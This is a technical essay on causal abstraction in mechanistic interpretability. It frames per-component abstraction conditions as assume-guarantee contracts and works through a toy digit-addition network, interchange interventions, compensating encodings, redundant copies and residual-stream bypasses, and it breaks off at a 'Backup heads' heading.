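# Causal abstraction as an interface specification between neural network components

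## Network components, high-level programs and contracts between them

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs, use it to test claims that a network follows some short program. Such claims are usually modular, matching each intermediate value of the program to one group of activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) and each step to one part of the network.

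Engineers who assemble systems from parts also want a specification for each part that someone can check without the rest of the system, and a proof that parts which meet their specifications make a correct whole. In software and system design, such a specification is called a contract. The question of whether causal abstraction can supply contracts for the parts of a neural network involves two bodies of theory that developed largely separately.

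### A network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the other variables. Y is a parent of X if changing Y alone can change what X's mechanism returns. If no chain of parents forms a loop, the model has exactly one solution, and computing each variable after its parents finds it.

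A feedforward neural network fits this definition without idealisation. Its variables are its neurons, and each neuron's mechanism is typically a weighted sum of earlier neurons' activations passed through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are known and an experimenter can read or overwrite any activation exactly, whereas people who study brains or economies have to infer mechanisms from noisy data.

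Overwriting an activation is a hard intervention, which replaces the mechanisms of the chosen variables with constants and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The network then recomputes everything downstream from the new values. Giving the network an input is also a hard intervention, on the input neurons. Hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order. If two act on the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier one.

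The high-level program is also a causal model, but it is small, its variables have names, and a person can state each of its mechanisms in one line.

### Adding three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce their method with a network that adds three numbers. Slightly trimmed (their version has an extra variable that copies z), the program takes x, y and z, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and computes

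S = x + y
O = S + z

There are 1,000 possible inputs, and S takes 19 values, from 0 to 18. In the network, component A writes an activation h that should hold S. Component B reads h, together with the activations that hold z, and writes the output.

A real network need not be this tidy. If it is fully connected, A also receives z, and h may vary with z in ways that don't affect B. The theory allows a program to be a correct abstraction of a network while having far fewer arrows than the network has connections.

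To connect the two models one needs an alignment. It sorts the network's neurons into non-overlapping cells, one for each program variable and one for leftovers that the program does not mention. For each program variable it also supplies an abstraction map, a function that reads a value of the variable off the activations in its cell. The map must reach every value of the variable, but it may be undefined on some activations. Suppose A writes a single number equal to S/10. Then the map for S multiplies h by 10 whenever the result is a whole number from 0 to 18, and has nothing to return for h = 0.437. (The cells need not consist of whole neurons. After a change of coordinates they can be directions in activation space, which matters a good deal in practice.)

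Usually nobody knows the map beforehand, so Geiger and colleagues build it from runs of the network. For example, they run the network on (4,5,6), record the value of h, and define that value to mean 9. If two inputs with different sums produce the same h, the construction fails, and the program is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. The map is defined only on reachable activations, which are those that some input in the domain produces. With 1,000 inputs, it covers at most 1,000 points of a continuous space, and a specification for B may well have to cover others.

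The test uses (1,2,3) as the base input and (4,5,6) as the source input. Without intervention, the program returns 6 on the base and 15 on the source, where S is 9. An interchange intervention runs the program on the base while fixing S to its value on the source, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, the experimenter runs it on (4,5,6), records h, then runs it on (1,2,3) with h fixed to the recorded activation and lets B finish the computation. If the output is 12, the network matches the program on this pair.

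A network that computes the total differently can make no mistakes on ordinary inputs and still give another answer after the swap. If A already adds all three digits and B only passes h along, the network returns 15 after the swap. If B ignores h and adds the digits by some other route, the network still returns 6, even if h encodes x + y perfectly. In that second case, a probe, meaning a small model trained to read information off activations, would find the sum in h but would not show that the network never uses it. This is the main reason Geiger and colleagues prefer interventions to probes.

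Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, turns the test into a number. Fix a probability distribution over interchange interventions. Then

IIA = the probability that the network's output after the swap equals the program's output after the same swap.

When base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. The addition network has a million ordered pairs of base and source. Under a uniform distribution over these pairs, the network that stores the full total in h has an IIA of 10%, because it matches the program only when base and source have the same z. The network that ignores h has an IIA of 6.7%, because it matches only when the two inputs have equal x + y. Both have 100% ordinary accuracy. A Stanford AI Lab blog post reports the same gap in models trained on tasks beyond toy arithmetic, which can behave perfectly on a task and still have imperfect IIA.

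On small problems, one can run every swap. Geiger and colleagues hand-wrote the weights of a network that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both don't. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 possible swaps of either intermediate value and 531,441 swaps of both at once from separate source inputs. Their code confirms that the network and program agree. Running every swap is not possible for trained language models. The 2021 paper applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many quantifiers and negations. A model based on BERT, a pretrained language model, got about 88% of test items right, and the swaps showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped logical program. An LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46% and showed no such structure. Trained networks usually follow a program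 only partly, and this result describes the program and network as a whole.

### Assumptions and guarantees

No component works properly on every possible input. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) give the example of a circuit whose input line carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. They conclude that a specification should say what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its environment. *A Logical View of Composition* states that the component need not guarantee anything when its environment violates the assumption.

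The assumption does not constrain the environment. A program may assume that its user never presses two keys at once, but it cannot prevent the user from doing so. Similarly, B cannot control the h it receives. B's environment is whatever supplies h and z. This is A and the input in an ordinary run, and an experimenter in an interchange test. B's guarantee must hold in every environment that meets the assumption, including untested ones.

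This was a commercial problem for carmakers and aircraft manufacturers, who bought subsystems from many suppliers and discovered mismatches late, when they put the pieces together. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone worked out the mathematics with that supply chain in mind in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007). A contract is a pair (E, G) of sets of behaviours, where E is the assumption and G is the guarantee (the paper uses other letters). An implementation I, also a set of behaviours, satisfies the contract when I ∩ E ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour in I that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.

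A new component can replace an old one if it assumes no more than the old contract allowed and guarantees no less. Suppose the new component satisfies (E′, G′), where E ⊆ E′ and G′ ⊆ G. Then I ∩ E ⊆ I ∩ E′ ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, so it also satisfies the old contract and can be installed without checking the rest of the system. In the addition network, someone could replace A with a component that accepts less precise encodings of the digits and writes the same values of h. A component that only works for digits up to 4 would break the rule because it assumes more. So would one that adds correctly but writes its sums in activations outside the old guarantee, since B may never have been required to handle those.

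Joining components takes a second rule. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, a paper of 1983, states it for two operations in sequence, and for A followed by B it comes to this:

1. The assumption on the whole network (x, y and z are digits) implies A's assumption.
2. A's guarantee, under that assumption, implies B's assumption.
3. The two guarantees together imply the guarantee on the whole, O = x + y + z.

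If A guarantees that h encodes x + y, and B guarantees to add z to whatever sum h encodes, the third check is done by substituting x + y for that sum, which gives x + y + z. The second check is probably harder to pass in a neural network, because B's assumption must cover every h that A may write.

Jones also used a forerunner of the abstraction map, the "retrieve function", which takes a concrete representation to the abstract value it stands for. It runs in that direction because one abstract value may have many representations. He required every abstract value to have at least one representation, just as the abstraction map must reach every value of its variable. He also required the function to be defined on every valid representation. A network has no predefined set of valid activations, so whoever writes B's contract has to specify one. An activation is admissible if it satisfies the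 contract's assumption, whether or not any real input produces it.

Contracts need more care when components depend on each other in a circle. Abadi and Lamport consider two components, each wired to the other. If each guarantees never to send a bad signal so long as it never receives one, the pair is safe. But if each guarantees only to send a signal eventually, provided that it eventually receives one, the reasoning fails because both can wait forever. Their theorem permits circular reasoning when the assumptions are safety properties, which require that something bad does not happen. An earlier rule by Amir Pnueli also handled "eventually", but it required an explicit induction. For a single pass through a feedforward network, Jones's three checks are enough because A finishes before B starts.

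*Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* distinguishes dividing up a whole system from joining parts that already have specifications, and this distinction does carry over. Nobody builds a trained network from specified components, so an analyst has to divide it up afterward. Each component's environment then consists of the other components, and people tend to leave that environment implicit. To reason about B alone, someone must write down what B may assume about h and then prove that A satisfies those assumptions.

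Lamport's later paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* argued that compositional reasoning is of little use once language issues are set aside. The addition network gives some support to this view, since checking all 1,000 inputs from end to end takes an instant, whereas a contract for B has to cover a continuum of activations. The case for contracts therefore depends on networks with too many inputs to enumerate, or on components that people intend to retrain or replace. Jones valued contracts for the second reason. They let each stage of development proceed from the specifications it inherits, and they prevent a false assumption from being discovered only in the final test of the assembled system, after others have built on it.

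### Composing and stacking

Geiger and colleagues note that exact transformations, a broad class of correct translations between causal models that includes causal abstractions, compose. If one model correctly translates a second, and the second correctly translates a third, then the first correctly translates the third, provided the maps fit together. In the addition example, dropping S from the two-step program leaves the one-step program O = x + y + z, which abstracts the two-step program. So if the two-step program abstracts the network, the one-step program does too. The composition theorem needed here is a different one, though the two are easy to confuse.

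That is stacking, which relates whole models at different levels of detail. A and B instead compose side by side within one model. The stacking theorem assumes that the two-step program abstracts the network, which is what separate facts about A and B would have to establish. The theorem therefore doesn't help us infer that the network is correct from the fact that A and B are each correct.

Interchange tests run A and B together and check the final output, and every h that B receives is one A produced on some input. A contract for B must hold for all admissible activations, even if A is removed or replaced. Does passing interchange tests establish such a contract for a component?

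## The exact causal-abstraction condition stated as a contract for each component

Researchers use interchange accuracy, which is a score, to support the claim that two causal models satisfy an equation, which either holds or doesn't. The equation concerns whole models, so it does not specify A or B individually in the addition network. Rewriting it for one component gives that component a contract, with an assumption and a guarantee.

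### The equation for whole models

The equation defines a relation called exact transformation. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for hard interventions, and Geiger and colleagues extended it to a wider class of edits to a model's mechanisms. Let M be a detailed model, such as a network, and M* a simpler one, such as a program. M* is an exact transformation of M if

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

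for every intervention I that ω can translate. M_I is the network after the intervention. Solve returns every assignment of values to variables that satisfies all of a model's mechanisms at once. For a feedforward network there is just one, the list of all activations in the run. τ translates a full list of activations into a full list of program values, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the program.

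There are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a state of the program. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the activations, or we can translate the intervention and run the program under it. The equation holds if both ways always end in the same state. Mathematicians then say that the diagram of these two paths commutes.

Like the abstraction maps, τ and ω may be undefined in places. Geiger and colleagues count the equation as false if τ is undefined on a solution. So if a permitted intervention makes A write h = 0.437, where τ is undefined, the program is not an exact transformation of the network, even if B produces the right answer. The equation also compares every program variable, not only the output as IIA does. τ must reach every program state it is supposed to cover, and ω must reach every program intervention it is supposed to cover. ω must also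 respect inclusion, so if one intervention fixes everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their translations.

The conditions so far allow τ to mix all the neurons together. Constructive abstraction is the special case in which τ comes from an alignment, so each program variable has its own cell. The alignment also determines ω. Overwriting some neurons translates to "set S to 9" if τ maps the network states that remain possible to exactly those program states in which S is 9 and everything else is free. Overwriting h with 0.9 meets this condition. If two neurons jointly encoded S, overwriting one would usually have no translation, because it would restrict the possible values of S without fixing it to one.

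Taken literally, this rule also translates overwriting a leftover neuron into doing nothing to the program, so overwriting one must never change the result. A leftover neuron that carries information from A to B can't meet that condition. In their worked example with pairs of shapes, Geiger and colleagues restrict ω to setting the inputs and swapping whole cells. The rest of this section does much the same, except that a cell's new contents need not come from another run.

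### The equation for one component

The program computes a variable Y from its parents X1, …, Xk by a function f. In the network, a component N computes the activation in Y's cell from the activations in the parents' cells. Each variable V has a chosen set D(V) of admissible activations, and the abstraction map τ_V is defined on all of them. The contract for N is as follows.

Assumption: a1 is in D(X1), …, and ak is in D(Xk).

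Guarantee: N(a1, …, ak) is in D(Y), and

τ_Y(N(a1, …, ak)) = f(τ_X1(a1), …, τ_Xk(ak)).

On the left side of the equation, we run the component and then decode its output. On the right side, we decode the inputs and then run one step of the program. This is the equation for whole models, restricted to one mechanism and to interventions that fix all of its parents.

In the addition network, let D(S) contain the 19 numbers 0, 0.1, …, 1.8, and let the map multiply by 10. A meets its contract if it writes (x + y)/10 for every pair of digits. B meets its contract if it returns 10h + z for each of those 19 values of h and each digit z.

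The output must lie in D(Y) as well as decode correctly, because the next component may not work on every activation that decodes to the right value. Suppose the cell for S has two neurons and the map adds them and multiplies by 10, so that (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both mean 9. Suppose also that B reads only the first neuron. If A writes (0, 0.9) on an input where the sum is 9, the map decodes it correctly, but B reads 0 and returns z. B's contract can cover only activations where the second neuron is 0, so D(S) must exclude (0, 0.9), and an A that writes it violates its own contract.

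A better B would add the two neurons before adding z. Its contract could then admit every pair whose sum is one of the 19 values. There are infinitely many such pairs, but an A that always writes its result in the first neuron produces only 19 of them. The rest are admissible but unreachable with this A. They matter if someone later replaces A with one that uses the second neuron or splits the value between both. A wider assumption gives whoever supplies A more freedom but makes B harder to verify. The program does not determine how wide the assumption should be, so two people who agree on the program and the maps can still write different contracts.

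Geiger and colleagues point out that program analysis has a related condition. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, analyses software by running it on simplified values, such as "positive" in place of 7. Each operation on numbers has a counterpart on simplified values, and the two must be consistent. Geiger and colleagues treat this framework as a special case of constructive abstraction, in which there are no loops and each simplified variable corresponds to a single concrete one. Abstract interpretation normally works one operation at a time, which is some reason to expect that this approach can work for networks.

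### Why the contracts compose

The theorem needs six premises, several of which the notation D(V) and τ_V has already smuggled in.

1. The program has no loops, so one can list its variables with all parents before their children.
2. The network's input activations are admissible and decode to the program's inputs.
3. Contracts on either side of an interface use the same abstraction map for it.
4. Whatever a component may write under its guarantee satisfies the assumption of every component that reads it.
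5. Each assumption restricts each parent's activation separately and accepts any combination of admissible ones.
6. A component's output depends on nothing except the activations in its declared parents' cells.

Two components can each satisfy their own contract and still give a wrong result together if the contracts don't share maps. For example, if A's contract maps h = 0.9 to 9 and B's contract multiplies h by 20 to get 18, the total will be wrong.

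An admissible intervention fixes the cells of any chosen set of program variables to admissible activations. We run the network under such an intervention, and run the program on the same inputs with the same variables fixed to the decoded values. By the theorem, every cell in the network then holds an admissible activation that decodes to the value of its variable in the program.

The proof is by induction on the ordered list of variables. The statement is true for the inputs because we assume that input activations are admissible and decode correctly. For any later variable Y, suppose the statement is true for every variable before it. There are two cases.

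If the intervention fixes Y's cell, the activation there is admissible because the intervention is admissible. The program also has Y fixed to the decoded value, so the statement is true for Y.

If the intervention leaves Y's cell alone, the component N computes the activation. By supposition, the parents' cells hold admissible activations that decode to the parents' values in the program. This satisfies N's assumption, even if some of those activations come from the ordinary run and the experimenter put others there. By N's guarantee, the activation it computes is admissible and decodes to f applied to the parents' program values. The program also computes Y by applying f to those values, so the statement is true for Y. By induction, it is true for every variable, including the output.

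Because the theorem covers every cell, not just the output, the commuting equation holds for all admissible interventions. The program is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network, as long as ω is restricted to those interventions.

Perfect interchange results follow from applying the theorem twice. The first application, to the source input with no intervention, shows that every activation the experimenter might record is admissible and decodes to the program's value on the source. Putting a recorded activation into the base run is therefore an admissible intervention, and its counterpart in the program sets the same variable to that value. The second application, to the base input with this intervention, shows that the outputs match. This holds for every base and source, so IIA is 100% under every probability distribution over swaps.

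The argument holds for multiple sources. An experimenter can take different cells from different runs, because each assumption allows all combinations. The experimenter can also record activations from a run that already contains a swap, because the theorem makes the activations in that run admissible too. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention. The contracts even cover activations that don't come from any run. With the two-neuron cell and the better B, someone could write (0.4, 0.5) into the cell by hand during the run on (1,2,3) and get 12, just as with a swap from (4,5,6).

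The premise about combinations is easy to overlook because an ordinary run never tests it. Suppose B's contract assumes that h and z come from the same input, as they always do in an ordinary run. In a swap they usually come from different inputs, so the contract doesn't constrain B, and B may fail the interchange test without violating it. Such contracts can still show that the network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but not that it follows the program under intervention.

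The implication holds in only one direction, because swaps never test admissible activations that no run produces. But when contracts are available, checking them can take far fewer tests than checking the whole. If each program value has one admissible activation, A needs 100 checks and B needs 190, while the whole has 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. The difference hardly matters here, but it does for a chain of nine components that adds up ten digits. That chain has ten billion inputs, but the running total before the last addition takes only 82 values, and all nine contracts together need 4,140 checks. If a value has a continuum of admissible activations, they cannot be enumerated, and each contract needs its own proof.

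### Networks that feed on their own output

Induction works because there is always a next variable whose parents already have values. If two components each depend on the other's output, there is no such variable. Geiger and colleagues allow causal models with loops, and their definition of Solve returns a set because a loop may have no solution or several. In their example, X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false, and Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5. This model has two solutions, (6, true) and (0, false). If Y is instead true exactly when X is at most 5, the model has no solutions.

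In a loop, the contracts still guarantee that if the network settles into a state in which all activations are admissible, that state decodes to a solution of the program. But the network may never settle. Suppose it has two codes for 6, a and a′, and two codes for true, b and b′. One component turns a into b and a′ into b′. The other turns b into a′ and b′ into a. Every step decodes correctly, so both contracts can hold, yet the activations cycle through a, b, a′, b′ indefinitely. The program has the solution (6, true), but the network has no settled state that corresponds to it, so the equation for whole models fails. Abadi and Lamport's warning about components that each wait for the other applies here.

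Most networks that take their own output as input do so one pass at a time. We can treat each pass as a separate copy of the components, which removes the loop and lets the induction run through the passes in order. This requires the extra condition that everything one pass may output is admissible as input to the next.

The addition network fails this condition if someone feeds O back in as x. A's contract assumes that x is a digit, but O can be as large as 27. Extending the assumption to 27 doesn't help, because the next total can reach 45. A network that returned only the last digit of the total would meet the condition, since its output is always a digit, and one set of contracts would cover any number of passes. Programmers use the term "loop invariant" for a condition that each pass preserves. A language model appends each token (a word or piece of a word) to its input before it computes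 the next one, so a contract for one of its components has to cover every text that the model might write.

The program also needs a separate variable for each pass. Otherwise it can't express an intervention on S in the third pass that leaves S alone in the fourth. Geiger and colleagues merge the passes of bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their original model has no loops and contains every intermediate list. The merged model has loops, accepts any sorted list as a solution, and no longer contains the individual swaps.

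### Mechanism-level abstraction

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, arrive at nearly the same condition using category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. They distinguish a model's components, which for a causal model are its mechanisms, from its queries. A query is a question about the assembled model, such as what it outputs on given inputs when someone sets S.

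In their terms, constructive abstraction is a relation between queries, so how the network arrives at its answers is irrelevant. For every set of program variables other than the inputs, overwriting the matching cells and then decoding must give the same result as decoding first and then fixing the variables in the program.

Component-level abstraction adds a relation between components. Each mechanism of the program must correspond to a specific piece of the network's wiring that leads from the parents' cells to the variable's cell, and decoding must commute with that piece. For each query, connecting the pieces as the program prescribes must also produce the network's own wiring diagram. A constructive abstraction with this further property is a mechanism-level causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull prove that a component-level abstraction always gives an abstraction between queries. As in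 the composition proof, this holds because a decoding step that can be moved past each component can be moved past any arrangement of them.

They call the new notion stronger because a program can answer every query correctly even when the network lacks such wiring. Suppose A in the addition network also receives z and copies it into a second neuron in the cell for S, and both B and the abstraction map ignore that neuron. The program still answers every query correctly and is a constructive abstraction. But no piece of the network computes the cell's contents from x and y alone, so nothing in the network corresponds to the mechanism S = x + y.

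Their Theorem 51 turns this into a condition on the partition of neurons into cells. The partition is simple if, for every program variable X, no neuron in another variable's cell has a path to X's cell that avoids the cells of X's parents. Leftover neurons that help to compute X's own neurons may have such a path. The theorem states that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when its partition is simple. In the copied-digit example, a path leads from z to the cell for S without passing through x or y, so the partition is not simple.

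This is the premise about undeclared inputs, expressed as a property of the network's graph. A slightly more lenient contract could declare z as an input to A, use a program function that ignores z, and require the guarantee to hold for every digit z. The composition proof would still work.

Models with random mechanisms must meet a stricter condition, which Lorenz and Tull call extra-simple. The collections for two different variables must not overlap at all. In their example, a hidden variable Z feeds both X and Y, while the program computes X and Y separately from the same input W. The program in effect computes Z twice, which gives the same result if Z is deterministic. If Z is random, the two results may differ, whereas the network uses one outcome for both X and Y. Under the weakest rules they consider for comparing diagrams, every neuron in a non-input parent's cell must also have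 a path to the child's cell.

One of their examples satisfies the conditions for both deterministic and random models. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition after seeing two advertisements, and the detailed model contains every vote. The simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33, records how many in each group voted yes, and reports whether the total exceeds 49. The abstraction map for a group counts its yes votes. As a contract, the step from votes to result covers all 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) voting patterns in each group, including those the advertisements would never produce. It holds for all of them because the result depends only on the counts.

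Theorem 51 also gives an equivalent description of these abstractions in terms of mechanisms and wiring alone. One can therefore establish a constructive abstraction of this kind without mentioning interventions, which Lorenz and Tull find surprising. They leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest has a simple partition. A simple partition seems unlikely in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because each layer adds its output to a running vector that also carries the input forward. The input can therefore reach later layers by routes that bypass the chosen cells.

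Lorenz and Tull's definition also differs from the contract in that its abstraction maps are defined on every activation, so every activation is admissible. For the addition network, such a map could round 10h to the nearest whole number and limit the result to between 0 and 18. It would then map h = 5 to 18. With z = 3, the program returns 21, but a B that computes 10h + z returns 53. The network fails the definition because of an activation that A would never write. Admissible sets remove this problem. If no component ever writes an activation outside them, one can treat them as the full ranges of the cells and apply the definition to what remains.

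Lorenz and Tull also define interchange abstraction, which is constructive abstraction limited to cell values that the network produces from inputs. A contract will often fall between the two, covering more activations than the network produces but fewer than it could in principle hold.

Lorenz and Tull present mechanism-level abstraction as new, but acknowledge that it appears implicitly in a 2025 paper by Englberger and Dhami, who independently described causal abstractions as maps that commute with mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull argue that this definition needs a correction and that the corrected version coincides with mechanism-level abstraction. It therefore does not cover constructive abstractions in general. Lorenz and Tull could distinguish the two because they worked with queries.

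### Commuting explanations

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also build their framework on a commuting condition, but it connects a network to explanations in human terms. They separate a model's syntax, which is the diagram of its components, from its semantics, which is the function that each component computes. Let R be the map that takes each component to its function. One interpretation, I_S, assigns explanations to components in the diagram. Another, I_C, assigns explanations to functions on the basis of their behaviour. The condition is

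I_S = I_C ∘ R.

If someone labels A "adds x and y" in the diagram, that label must match the explanation one would give after examining the function A computes. Two components that compute the same function can't have different labels just because they sit in different places.

This rules out labels that have no basis in behaviour, but it is much weaker than a contract because, as Gauderis and colleagues note, describing every component as "a mathematical function" would satisfy it. They add compositional faithfulness, which requires that one can reconstruct each component's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. The reconstructed components compose to the original network when ε = 0, but when ε is positive, the error of the whole depends on how errors propagate from one component to the next.

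Like a contract, compositional faithfulness applies to each component separately, but the two differ in what they compare. A contract compares decoded values, so A may write (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9) as long as both are admissible and mean 9. Gauderis and colleagues compare the functions themselves, so a reconstruction that wrote one code where the original wrote the other would count as an error unless the chosen distance measure ignored the difference.

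Gauderis and colleagues also consider what they call syntactic refinement, which replaces a component with a diagram of simpler ones that computes the same function. They relate it to the strict form of Lorenz and Tull's component-level abstraction, in which the abstraction maps change nothing. An analyst could use it to split B into smaller parts without changing the interface at h. Causal abstraction starts from a program someone has already proposed, whereas Gauderis and colleagues want to find a good decomposition first and extract candidate programs from it.

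The distance measure can cover natural data, task-relevant data, or data from interventions. A check on natural data alone covers only reachable activations, so a component can pass it and still violate its contract on other admissible activations.

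## What an interchange test shows about a single component

If every component meets its contract, every interchange test succeeds, but a network can also pass every possible swap when one component violates the contract its designers agreed on. Swaps can also fail even though every component works as intended.

### What perfect results establish

Suppose the addition network gives the right output for all million pairs of base and source. The sources (4,5,6) and (2,7,0) both set S to 9 in the program, so on any base the program returns the same output for both. The network matches the program, so it also returns the same output for both, even if A produces a different activation for each. Reachable activations with the same program value therefore have the same effect on the output.

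In symbols, let h(s) be the activation that A writes on source s, and let N(b, h) be the network's output on base b with h in the cell for S. Perfect results mean that

N(b, h(s)) = S(s) + z(b)

for every b and s. If S(s) = S(s′), then N(b, h(s)) = N(b, h(s′)) for every b.

The equation also implies that A never writes the same activation for two different sums, because that activation would then have to produce two different outputs for the same z. This depends on the program, though. If the program reported only whether x + y + z is even, A could store only whether x + y is even and still pass every swap. No function could then recover S from h.

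If the interchange test gives perfect results, one can write contracts for A and B afterward. Let D(S) be the set of reachable activations, and decode each one as the sum of the digits that produced it. A meets its contract by construction, and the swaps have already checked B on every reachable activation with every digit z. But these contracts cover only the activations that this A produces, in whatever code it happens to use. To replace one of the components, or verify B before A exists, one needs a contract that can be written without looking at the other component.

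### Compensating encodings

Suppose the designers agree that h should equal S, without the factor of 10 used in earlier examples. A wrongly writes x + y + 1, but B was trained alongside A and subtracts 1. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), the activation recorded from the source is 10, and B correctly returns 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. B's output is also correct for all the other pairs in the million, so IIA is 100% despite the fault in A.

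Now someone replaces B with a component that adds h and z, which they verified against h = S. The same swap returns 13, which is one too high, and so is every ordinary answer. If they keep the old B and install a correct A instead, every answer is one too low.

Both original components meet a contract in which the value h represents the sum h − 1, but neither meets the contract in which h represents the sum h. The test shows that some abstraction map works for this pair of components, whereas a contract needs one map that both sides share. An offset of 1 is a mild case, since A could use the numbers 0 to 18 as arbitrary labels for the 19 sums, as long as B translates the labels back before it adds z. There are 19! such codes, about 1.2 × 10^17, and all of them have an IIA of 100%.

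In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues criticise IIA because it never compares internal representations directly. They discuss an example by Scheurer and colleagues in which the network stores 1/x where the program has x. For positive inputs, interchange tests can't distinguish this program from one that describes the network correctly.

Palumbo and colleagues instead require an analyst to supply both the abstraction map and a concretization map, which turns a program value into an activation, for each interface. For two of their four main axioms, the analyst decodes the network's activation and compares it with the program's value. For the other two, the analyst encodes a program value, inserts it into the network and compares the final output. If both maps treat h as equal to S, the network with the offset fails on every input. On (4,5,6), its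 activation decodes to 10 instead of 9. If the analyst inserts 9, B returns 9 + 6 − 1 = 14 instead of 15.

This only works if the analyst fixes the maps before the test. Otherwise, the analyst can pick h − 1 and pass, and more flexible maps can hide larger discrepancies. Palumbo and colleagues note that linear maps would expose the 1/x network, since no three points on that curve lie on a line. But a linear map with a constant term fits the offset perfectly.

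### Redundant copies

Suppose the network has three copies of A, each of which writes S to its own neuron, and B adds z to the median of the three. The third copy is broken and always writes 0. When the sum is 9, the neurons hold 9, 9 and 0, and the median is still 9. If the cell for S contains all three neurons, each swap replaces all three together, and the network passes for every pair.

Together, the components compute S correctly, with the median as the abstraction map, but the result gives no information about the third copy. If someone later replaces the first copy with one that occasionally writes 0, the median drops to 0 on those inputs. The replacement would have been harmless if the third copy had worked.

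An analyst can examine the copies separately by giving the program three variables, S1, S2 and S3, and a step that takes their median. Swapping only the third copy still reveals nothing. In the program, the other two values outvote the new one, and in the network the swap replaces 0 with 0. The analyst has to perform a joint intervention, which fixes several activations at once. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), swapping the first and third copies gives the program the values 9, 3 and 9, so it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The network has 9, 3 and 0, and returns 3 + 3 = 6. (Swapping a working copy by itself can also produce a mismatch, if the source has a smaller sum than the base, but the mismatch doesn't identify the broken copy.)

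Redundancy can also make sound components fail the test. Suppose two correct copies write S, and B adds z to their average. If an analyst has found only one copy and swaps it, the output is (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9 instead of 12. The IIA is 6.7%, the same as for a network that ignores h. Swapping both copies gives 12. Whether the single swap counts against B depends on B's contract. If the contract assumes that the two copies agree, the pair (9, 3) is inadmissible, and B may return anything.

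Palumbo and colleagues state their main axioms for components in a chain, but an appendix extends them to graphs. Each network node then corresponds to one program node and has its own pair of maps, and the tests replace nodes one at a time. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if two sibling nodes carry redundant information and the program misdescribes both, replacing either one may have no effect on the output because the other masks it. This masking applies to tests of the output, but decoding each node directly would still reveal a copy that always holds 0, provided its map is fixed.

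One remedy is to merge the siblings into a single node, but then they can't be checked independently. Palumbo and colleagues also sketch a more general axiom. When any set of nodes is replaced with the corresponding program steps, with values converted wherever a program step meets a network component, each node must agree with its value in the ordinary run on all but a fraction ε of inputs. They call the axiom preliminary and concede that it can't be evaluated efficiently in its current form.

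There are too many sets to test them all. A network with n components has 2^n sets, and the 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text), so it has about 2 × 10^43 sets of heads. Testing only small sets can miss effects. If B takes the median of seven copies of a value, the median stays the same unless at least four copies change, so changing any of the 63 sets of one, two or three copies has no effect on the output.

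Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the problem as a formula. Researchers often call it patching when they overwrite an activation with one from another run. For a set C of components,

effect of patching C = sum of the effects of patching each member alone + sum of the interactions for every subset of C with two or more members.

If the output is the median of three working copies, replacing one copy's value with its value from the source does not change the output, while replacing two changes it by 6. The entire effect is an interaction between copies, which no test of a single copy can measure. If the output is instead the average of two copies, each replacement alone changes it by 3 and both together change it by 6, so there is no interaction.

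Contracts avoid the search over sets because the composition theorem covers every joint swap once each copy of A has been checked separately. However, some of the work moves to B, whose contract must cover every way the three copies can disagree, or 19³ × 10 = 68,590 cases instead of 190. This number also grows exponentially, but with the number of copies B reads rather than the size of the network.

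### Paths around the interface

The composition theorem requires each component to depend only on the cells declared as its inputs. This is hard to satisfy in transformers because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, every component has a bypass through the residual stream, the running vector that carries the input forward. For an attention head, the bypass includes the other heads in the same layer.

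Perfect results on all pairs rule out one kind of bypass. Since x and y varied freely across the bases and the output depended only on h and z, the base's x and y have no effect on the output as long as h is reachable. But B could still use them when h is not reachable. Suppose B first checks whether h is one of the 19 valid codes, and adds x and y itself if it isn't. Every swap still succeeds, but if we disable A by fixing h at −1, the network still answers every ordinary question correctly, and A appears to have no function.

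The contract for B therefore has to declare x and y as inputs too, and its guarantee has to hold for all their values. In a transformer, a component reads the whole residual stream, so the contract needs an assumption about the rest of the vector and a guarantee that changes allowed by that assumption don't alter the decoded result. If they do, the program omits a causal dependency.

#### Backup heads

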